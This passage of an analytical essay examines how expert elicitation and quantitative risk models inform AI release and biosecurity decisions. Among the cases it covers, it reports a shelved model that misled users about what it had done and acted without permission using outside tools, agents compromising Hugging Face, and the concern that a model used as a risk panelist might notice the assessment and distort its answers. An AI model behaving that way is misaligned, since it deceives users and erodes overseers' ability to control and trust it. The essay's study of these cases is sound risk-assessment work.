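A single company can use these figures only in part, because it can protect its own model against jailbreaks but cannot make suppliers screen their customers. The estimates are also conditional on AI in general having reached some level of ability, so they don't measure how much risk one more release would add. If a rival's model already has the same ability, the added risk might be small.

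Most participants thought that no model would match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so by April 2025. By the panel's own figures, that put the risk for 2028 at 1.5 percent, five times the baseline. But the experts may have been imagining a much more capable AI when they gave that figure. If an ordinary 2025 model could match the best virologists, the test may be a weaker sign of danger than the experts had assumed, or AI may be advancing faster than they thought. The first explanation would lower the estimate and the second would raise it, and only asking the experts again could show which they believed.

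The institute's summary does not describe any company delaying or restricting a release because of the forecast. The study could still help a company decide which test should trigger safeguards, because it links a particular score to a particular rise in risk.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to turn one model's test results into an estimate of harm, meant to support go/no-go decisions about developing and releasing models. The researchers, from the AI risk management group SaferAI, tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, measuring losses in dollars.

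They begin by choosing a few attack scenarios that seem plausible and representative from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage a successful attack does. They use experts and historical records to estimate a baseline without AI, then make a second set of estimates that accounts for AI's help.

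Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year. Each attempt has four steps, with success rates of 50, 40, 50 and 80 percent, so 8 percent of attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected loss is $16 million a year. Now suppose an AI model raises the second step from 40 to 60 percent and lets each group make eight attempts a year. The success rate rises to 12 percent and the expected loss to $38.4 million. Raising the last step to 100 percent instead would have increased the success rate only to 10 percent. Breaking an attack into steps shows which AI abilities matter most and where defenders should concentrate.

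Experts link AI's abilities to these percentages. The analysts take a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask the experts how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if this were the hardest task their AI could solve. The experts use the IDEA protocol and give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The analysts then draw a curve through the answers. When a new model appears, they can use the curve to estimate its risk without reconvening the experts, which would avoid the delays that caused many of the elicitations in medicine and air pollution to come too late.

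A computer simulation combines the ranges. On each run it picks one expert at random and draws every value from that person's answers, so someone who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the others. Murray and colleagues also tested one reviewer's attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests he was paying attention but does not show that the other nine were right.

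The method has weaknesses that matter for release decisions. The curve stops at the hardest task in the benchmark, and a new model may solve every task. The method also simplifies how the factors depend on one another. Suppose two steps each have an equal chance of a 20 or 60 percent success rate, depending on how much AI helps. The chance of completing both steps averages 16 percent if the two rates are independent, but 20 percent if the same AI ability determines both, which makes the expected loss a quarter higher. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably also underestimate rare, very large losses.

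Even a perfect estimate of risk needs a limit to be compared with. Murray and colleagues note that company frameworks set limits on capability but not on the resulting risk. In aviation, by contrast, US regulators require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The AI model in the invented example, at $38.4 million a year, would fail a limit of $30 million. If there were no limit, a company could cite the same analysis to call that figure acceptable or unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

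### Language models as panelists

A single scenario model can take human experts who understand both AI and the danger in question up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model answer as five imaginary security specialists. Its answers followed the same trend as those of one of two human groups, but they were much more doubtful than human experts' that a model able to solve a whole benchmark of hacking exercises would be useful to real attackers.

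In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the idea more widely. A conventional Delphi study takes three to four months, and AI companies can release models faster than that. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to launch its successor in October, so a panel convened at the first launch would have reported after the second. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with copies of a language model, each given a different professional background, and had another copy summarize their arguments between rounds.

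Nobody can check an estimate of how likely a future attack is, so the researchers tested the panel on quantities with known answers, much as the Classical Model uses seed questions. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it. For the two most advanced models tested, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 from always guessing the average of the other agents.

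The panels did badly when Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, and on two of the three benchmarks their estimates were negatively correlated with the truth. Most of the improvement from revealing the names came from learning which agents were involved, so the panels were probably relying on what they knew about the relative strength of familiar systems. A company deciding whether to release a new model can't count on that knowledge. On one benchmark, the biggest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the others the panel had seen, which is the usual situation when a leading company releases its next model.

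Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to rerun three human elicitations, two on cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The models agreed with the human panels on most quantities and differed most over distant dates and open-ended counts. In one of the cyberattack studies, Lorenz and Fritz traced a persistent gap between the models and the human experts to an ambiguous question, clarified it and ran the model panel again. Human experts would rarely be available for a rerun, and being able to check how much an answer depends on wording may be the best argument for using model panels. But agreement with human experts is informative only to the extent that those experts are accurate, and the panelists' own ranges contained the true benchmark result in only 39 to 80 percent of cases.

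In 2026, 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk analysis discussed these methods at a workshop. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that participants thought meaningful estimates require people who know both a field such as virology and the current state of AI, and that such people are rare. Some participants doubted that language models could replace these experts. Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because the estimator would be the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might notice that it was being used in a safety assessment and distort its answers.

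Jackson, Murray and their colleagues also stress that no one has validated these risk models against real catastrophes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the models would defeat their purpose. The criticism is credible partly because Jackson and Murray had each developed one of the methods under review.

Participants also observed that a model covering only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk, which makes it more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. If the company's limit is $30 million and one scenario already costs $38.4 million, the company knows enough to stop. If the limit is $50 million, the omitted scenarios might add another $20 million and push the total over it, so the model doesn't prove that the release is safe.

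### What OpenAI acted on

In December 2025, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*. This was an executive judgment, and it made it unnecessary to elicit expert estimates of whether a model was "high" risk, since OpenAI would apply the precautions anyway. The company also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders. The council could have become a standing expert panel, but OpenAI described its role as close collaboration with the company's teams, not as estimating probabilities.

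The next level up, "critical", covers models that could attack well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. In 2026, OpenAI said its unreleased Astra model had done well enough in preliminary evaluations that "we cannot rule out" this level, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

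Measurement and a rule about how to act when in doubt mattered most here. If a company acts whenever it cannot rule something out, a panel's estimate of a 10 percent chance has the same effect as an estimate of 60 percent. The authorities on Guadeloupe in 1976 were in a similar position if they really meant to accept no public risk. A panel could have changed OpenAI's course only by persuading it that the chance was close to zero.

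The choice of who should get the model's strongest abilities was better suited to elicitation. Wider access helps defenders find weaknesses in their own systems but also gives attackers more opportunities, and nobody has measured either effect well. The analyst firm Futurum Group writes in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that Anthropic and Google also reserved their most capable cyber configurations for vetted users, and that the three companies reached this conclusion independently. But the companies are competitors that follow one another's launches closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate analyses would be.

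OpenAI interrupted its training because of an accident, not a forecast. After its agents compromised Hugging Face, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain large runs for longer. OpenAI says it used the time to isolate its systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment thresholds, the standards for how reliably a model does what people intend. It restarted the main run on August 28. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources toward safety. An expert panel might have warned that such an incident was likely, but once it had happened, OpenAI didn't need an estimate.

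### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

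By these accounts, internal tests and the concerns of the researchers who ran them led to the decision. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That verdict depends on where someone sets the bar as well as on test scores. OpenAI had raised its alignment thresholds a few weeks earlier, after the Hugging Face incident, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a standard it would have passed in the spring. If so, the incident also influenced the release decision.

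A structured elicitation could have estimated how much harm the extra deception would cause among millions of users, which the tests did not measure. It probably would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI could keep offering the existing model, which did better on both measures, and expected its future models to be more capable than the one it was giving up. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore meant going without its improved performance for some months, a modest loss if the alternative was a product that misleads its users. An estimate would have mattered more if the new model had been safer on one measure and less safe on the other.

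There are less flattering explanations for the decision. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies faced new pressure over the misuse of their models. Earlier that month, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity, and a company short of computing power loses less by holding back a product. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, was somewhat suspicious of the company's talk of slowing down. Still, Jain's account is specific and reflects badly on the model, and a company looking only for good publicity could have postponed the launch without admitting that its newest system was more deceptive.

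### Promises a company can revise

A published threshold is useful evidence only if the company keeps to it when doing so is against its interests. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. OpenAI wrote in the new version that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line.

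A sensible argument for the clause is that if a rival has already released a dangerous model without protection, people who want to misuse AI can use that model, so one company's safeguards prevent less harm. The biology panel's estimate of 0.4 percent also assumed that AI companies in general adopted the safeguards. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lead all the others to loosen their standards. The argument also treats protection as all or nothing, when each additional unprotected model gives attackers another option and makes it harder for officials to contain the damage. OpenAI's wording does not commit the company to estimating how much the risk has changed before it adjusts anything. An independent panel could provide that estimate, which would help outsiders judge whether an adjustment was justified or just convenient for the company.

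Companies also revise their frameworks because the technology advances beyond what the frameworks were written for. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company's new requirements vary with the level of risk it sees. Tightening rules after an accident is better than keeping outdated ones. But when the same company writes the rule, runs the test and can change both, an outsider has trouble showing that any result compelled the company's decision. In New Zealand, by contrast, GNS Science fixed its limits before it calculated the risk of particular trips.

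The law now limits this freedom somewhat. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach and noted that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Jackson and colleagues point out that the European code calls for "state of the art" methods for modeling risk but does not define that term. A company could therefore satisfy the code with a careful elicitation or, perhaps, a much looser method.

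On the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those that support nuclear plants and aircraft. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Elicited probabilities could form part of the evidence, as they did for Yucca Mountain. But a company that writes and judges its own safety case has no equivalent of the regulator that sent the Department of Energy back to drill.

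### A yardstick for everyone

A company that pauses development alone can lose customers to its rivals. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories was possible, although agreement would be difficult. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a more detailed proposal that the company made on November 30. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change as people became more confident in the safeguards. OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt it competitively, and argued that common rules would let each laboratory know what its rivals had to do. This argument is partly self-interested, since OpenAI would benefit if competitors accepted the same delay,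 but the risk of losing customers by pausing alone supports it.

To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came next at position i, its perplexity over N words is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means its uncertainty was about the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

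Perplexity has an advantage over expert judgment because anyone with access to the model and an agreed text can calculate it, and there is no panel whose membership people can dispute. But it does not measure danger. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions, and its skill at predicting text could not have revealed either fault. The large training runs that OpenAI held back that summer used reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks instead of accurate prediction, so perplexity may miss much of the progress that worried the company.

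Somebody would also have to choose the score at which developers must stop. This requires an estimate of how much more harm a model with a perplexity of 3 could do than one with a perplexity of 4, and nobody has measured that. In principle, experts could supply the estimate using the method Murray and colleagues devised, judging each step of a scenario at several levels of perplexity instead of several levels of benchmark difficulty. They would find this harder, because a benchmark task at least describes something a model can do. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but its proposal did not specify the level that would trigger the check or what a developer would have to do to pass.

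## What makes an elicitation bear on a decision

In many elicitations, experts supply a probability before anyone has decided what to do with it. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI similarly left open the level at which developers would have to stop and check their safeguards. An elicitation might have more influence on a decision if the decision owner commissions it, sets a threshold for action beforehand, and replies to the results in writing. It might also help if the questions match the available options, the answers arrive in time, and the results reach everyone exposed to the risk.

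The cases allow a rough test of the conditions that are easiest to check.

| Case | Did the decision owner commission it? | Was there a rule for using the number? | Was it ready in time? | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand volcano fieldwork | Yes | Yes, limits on hourly risk | Yes | Staff left some data uncollected |
| Antibiotic subscription fee | Yes | Yes, a price per QALY | Yes | The estimate fed into the starting figure for negotiations |
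| Montserrat | Yes | No | Usually | Few changes, if any, to the danger zones |
| US repository sites, 1986 | Yes | No | Yes | The department chose the sites that had led its earlier ranking |
| EPA's fine particle study | Yes | No | Too late for the 2006 standard, in time for later rules | Wider published ranges |
| Surveys of AI researchers | No | No | No particular decision | Citations by campaigners |

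The decision owner commissioned the work in five of these cases, but the number clearly influenced what happened only in the first two. Only those two had a rule that turned the number into a permission or a payment. Six cases are too few to prove that such rules work. A rule also makes influence easier to see, so some of the difference may be in the records rather than in the influence itself. Officials on Montserrat may often have followed the committee's advice without recording it.

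### Evidence from forecasting programs

Donors have paid for many forecasts in the hope of improving decisions. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction-market site, estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and saw little sign that it had improved decisions. The post is an opinion piece, not an audit, but it prompted people who run forecasting programs to describe their best evidence.

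The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed AI companies' policies and senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. The most specific public example concerned Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Participants in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks, and the institute heard that the forecasts had played a role. This may well be instrumental use, although Coefficient Giving is not a neutral user of forecasts because it also funds forecasting research.

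Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, but continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds. The closure alone doesn't show that the forecasts failed to influence anyone.

Eva Vivalt, who studied how policymakers update their beliefs, wrote in a reply to the post that she knew of no randomized trials of forecasting's effect but was working on one. She expected the vast majority of organizations interested in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them. She suggested estimating the share of an organization's spending that forecasts inform, then how much of that spending they shift. If forecasts inform 5 percent of a $1 billion budget and shift a tenth of that, they have redirected $5 million. An evaluator would still need to show that the money was better spent as a result.

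Having an owner doesn't guarantee that anyone will rely on the number. In 2025, after the US government began cutting foreign aid, GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to health programs, collected forecasts of US spending on global health. The forecasters predicted cuts of about 50 percent, with a range of 15 to 90 percent. GiveWell put little weight on any one figure and concluded mainly that large cuts were plausible. That is a sensible reading of such a wide range and a clear example of conceptual use. If GiveWell had planned, for example, to reserve money for any cut above 30 percent, the same forecasts could have triggered the plan.

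Some programs aren't designed to inform decisions directly. One participant in the same debate said that yearly surveys asking hundreds of people to predict AI progress are meant to show how events compare with expectations and who predicts well. A funder should judge those surveys by whether they identify good forecasters, whom a later panel could recruit.

### Questions that match the choice

An estimate of the chance of disaster does not show how much any action would reduce it. The Montserrat panel dealt with this by drawing risk curves with and without an evacuation. But a panel can only answer a limited number of questions, so somebody has to choose which are worth asking.

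In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to choose forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions that events could settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their own forecast of extinction would change if it did or did not happen.

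The ranking of questions depends on how much their answers are expected to change a belief. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent. One event has a 10 percent chance of happening and would raise this estimate to 11 percent. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to 1 percent. Learning whether it happens would move the estimate by 1.8 points on average. A second event would raise the estimate to 52 percent but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so learning whether it happens would move the estimate by 0.1 points on average. Asking about the first event is therefore worth more, even though the second is more alarming.

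McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of theirs scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The best one was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. However, the sample of forecasters was tiny, and the interviews took a lot of work.

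The answer to a question may change beliefs without changing the decision. In the invented case, a pause in AI development is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1.25 percent. The event with a 10 percent probability matters because its absence would lower the estimated chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, below the threshold. If the threshold were 15 percent, neither outcome would change the decision. The ranking should therefore count only changes in the estimate that cross a threshold, which the decision owner must supply.

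Forecasts can also be conditional on a test that a company plans to run. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with language models as well.

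The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when they assumed that a repeat of the trial would find that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. A company with a limit of 0.5 percent could therefore decide before the repeat trial that such a result would require more safeguards, which would make the result harder to explain away afterwards.

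### Timing, replies and reach

An estimate needs an expiry date as well as a delivery date. GNS Science's eruption odds are valid for one to thirteen weeks, depending on the alert level. A fixed period suits AI less well than volcanoes, because a single test result can make an AI estimate obsolete overnight. The owner could instead name the results that would require a new estimate.

Active Site's trial produced one such result. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with language models to finish all three core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier biology study, AI was instead ahead of the forecasts.

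There is less evidence that requiring a written reply makes an elicitation influence the decision. The energy secretary's published reasons for choosing Hanford let outsiders criticize the choice but did not change it, and Montserrat's scientists received no reasons. A general duty to explain decisions isn't enough, since NICE publishes its reasoning but usually doesn't discuss the elicitation. The decision's owner should have to state the panel's estimate and what the owner would have done without it.

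The last condition matters because people exposed to a danger, such as the pilots whom GNS Science hired, make decisions too. Full publication is harder for biological risks, because a detailed account of where AI helps most might help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which would let a regulator see more than the public. The public could still learn the overall estimate and which safeguards it assumed.

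### What one safeguard is worth

The biology study shows how these conditions fit together. Suppose a government could buy a safeguard that removed the whole increase its median expert expected from virologist-level AI, from a 0.3 to a 1.5 percent yearly risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, it would prevent

(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year.

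*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central value of a statistical life as $14.4 million for deaths avoided in 2028, with a low value of $6.7 million and a high value of $22 million. At the central value, the safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than about $17.3 billion a year.

That figure depends on the median expert's estimate. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters about nearly the same event. A quarter of them put the baseline risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. If all of them agreed with the biology panel that AI would multiply the risk by five, the first group's estimates would rise to 0.025 percent or less and the second group's to 5 percent or more.

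| Baseline risk per year | Expected deaths prevented | Worth at $6.7 million per life | Worth at $14.4 million | Worth at $22 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 20 | $0.13 billion | $0.29 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 0.3% (median) | 1,200 | $8.0 billion | $17.3 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 4,000 | $26.8 billion | $57.6 billion | $88 billion |

A safeguard that cost $5 billion a year would be worth it to the median forecaster but not to the lower-quartile forecaster, whichever value of life they used. At $20 billion, the median forecaster would reject it at the central value of life and accept it at the high one. Changing the value of life changes the amount worth spending by a factor of about three, while moving between the two quartiles changes it by a factor of 200. Better evidence about the risk would therefore do more to settle this choice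 than agreement on the value of life.

The median is also the wrong figure for a single decision, as in the example of the town below the volcano. If the three baseline estimates in the table were equally likely to be right, the figure to use would be their mean, 0.435 percent, which would make the safeguard worth about $25 billion at the central value. A government would therefore buy the $20 billion safeguard if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

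The table also counts every death equally, wherever it happens, and biologists cannot settle whether an agency should do that. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If an epidemic killed people in proportion to population, an agency that counted only American lives would value the safeguard at about $0.7 billion a year, and would reject it at a cost of $5 billion.

The size of the event matters just as much. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled attacks by individuals or very small groups. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI helped plan attacks and enabled another 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to make viruses as complex as influenza. The increase is smaller than the biology panel's, but it implies 12,000 additional expected deaths a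 year, ten times as many as the panel's, because the modeled epidemics are far deadlier than the 100,000-death minimum.

Righetti values those deaths at about $100 billion, which he compares with the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave median estimates that imply only about 6,000 additional deaths. Those deaths come to $50 billion at Righetti's value of roughly $8 million per life, $86 billion at Kearsley's central value, and $132 billion at the high value. Only the last is above the threshold, so whether the danger counts as severe could depend on which value of life OpenAI's staff picked.

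### Objections to fixed rules

People who dislike the consequences of crossing a limit can shade their estimates, pick sympathetic experts or move the limit. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview about his career, Cooke says that experts could in theory game his method but that it would be easy to spot. He suspected only one expert on one panel of letting business interests affect the answers. This is mildly reassuring, but he is unlikely to have noticed every successful attempt, and decision owners have more opportunity than experts to influence the outcome. OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model.

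Limits should be open to revision because they sometimes need to change. Publishing each change with its date and reasons lets readers tell a correction from an excuse. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), a US regulator, did this when it withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life. It cited weak evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to support the rules it wanted. Anyone who disagrees can recalculate a rule's benefits with both values. Similarly, if a threshold changes while an AI company is preparing a release, the company could report whether the model would have passed the old one.

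AI offers few seed questions because the catastrophes that matter have not happened, but some near-term questions can be scored. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions that the laboratory trial had settled. Superforecasters did better than the biosecurity experts, and virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. The best-scoring fifth had put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone. If AI multiplied the risk by five, the safeguard would be worth about $10.4 billion under the lower estimate and $17.3 billion under the higher one, so weighting the panel toward the best scorers would mean rejecting the safeguard if it cost $15 billion.

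It is not known whether skill at predicting novices' laboratory work carries over to predicting epidemics. Cooke's standard reply to such doubts is to ask whether you would give equal weight on the real questions to an expert who did well on the seed questions and one who was badly overconfident. Most people wouldn't. That justifies giving the first expert some extra weight, but not nearly all the weight, as the Classical Model can when calibration scores differ by orders of magnitude. With so few questions, an analyst could report both the weighted and unweighted results and check whether they fall on the same side of the threshold.

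A single figure can also hide value judgments. The $17.3 billion total depends on judgments about the price of a life and whose lives count, but shows neither. The Department of Energy's 1986 analysis kept such judgments separate by having specialists estimate the facts and managers set the trade-offs. Righetti published an online calculator in which readers can enter their own assumptions. Leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgment, because officials still make it. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that when EPA stopped putting a money value on deaths from fine particles, it in effect treated them as having no monetary value.

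Officials might use a panel to escape blame. Cooke's account of what experts agree to suggests a way to divide the responsibility. Before the elicitation, the experts agree to accept the combined result as the panel's answer, though they need not believe it themselves. An expert who later withdraws has to show how the procedure went wrong. Experts and analysts are then responsible for the estimate, and the decision owner, who set the threshold, is responsible for the action. Prosecutors can make similar distinctions. For example, the charge against GNS Science over its pilots did not cover the accuracy of its eruption odds.

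The strongest objection is that elected officials may be right to act against the elicited number. They have to consider fairness, the law, public consent and other uses of the money, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. The energy secretary had a good reason to depart from the 1986 ranking because the law favored sites in different kinds of rock. Touzet and colleagues likewise leave the level of tolerable AI risk to policymakers.

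This is a good argument against automatic rules for large political choices, but not against thresholds, which can determine who has to decide and what they have to explain. GNS Science's rule mostly works this way, by passing riskier trips to more senior managers. An AI law could let a minister approve a model above the limit, provided the minister signed a public statement of why the benefits justified the risk.

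### The value of the record

A documented elicitation can be worth having even when it changes nothing at the time, partly because people can learn from the recorded answers. Officials who relied on phone calls would have no answers to score. Cooke says that the 1975 reactor safety study raised the problems of combining and checking judgments by publishing all its experts' raw answers. Parry and colleagues could not have shown that virologists overestimated the novices without collecting the forecasts before the results came in.

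Records also help courts and inquiries. Because GNS Science had dated its estimates, Steve Sparks could tell the Whakaari trial how much the odds of an eruption had risen beforehand. GNS Science had no such record of what its pilots had heard.

A published record also lets later readers see when officials ignored advice. Anyone could check the choice of Hanford against the ranking the Department of Energy had published. The public can't check AI companies' policies against the private forecasts that informed them. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has shared its case studies mainly with its funders, who have a stake in finding that their money was well spent.

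Some elicitations have to be confidential, but not necessarily forever. A company could deposit a panel's questions, answers and thresholds with an independent auditor before making its decision, and publish them after a fixed delay with the sensitive details removed. Once told the final decision, the auditor could check whether it was consistent with the panel's estimate and the threshold.

Documentation also has drawbacks. Officials who expect an inquiry to examine the estimate may prefer not to request one, and managers at GNS Science already follow the calculated risk more strictly than their rule requires. The first problem is easier to fix, because a law or company policy can require an elicitation for certain kinds of decision. Excessive caution is harder to prevent, because after an accident there is a record of who approved the trip, while a failure to collect data rarely prompts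 an inquiry.
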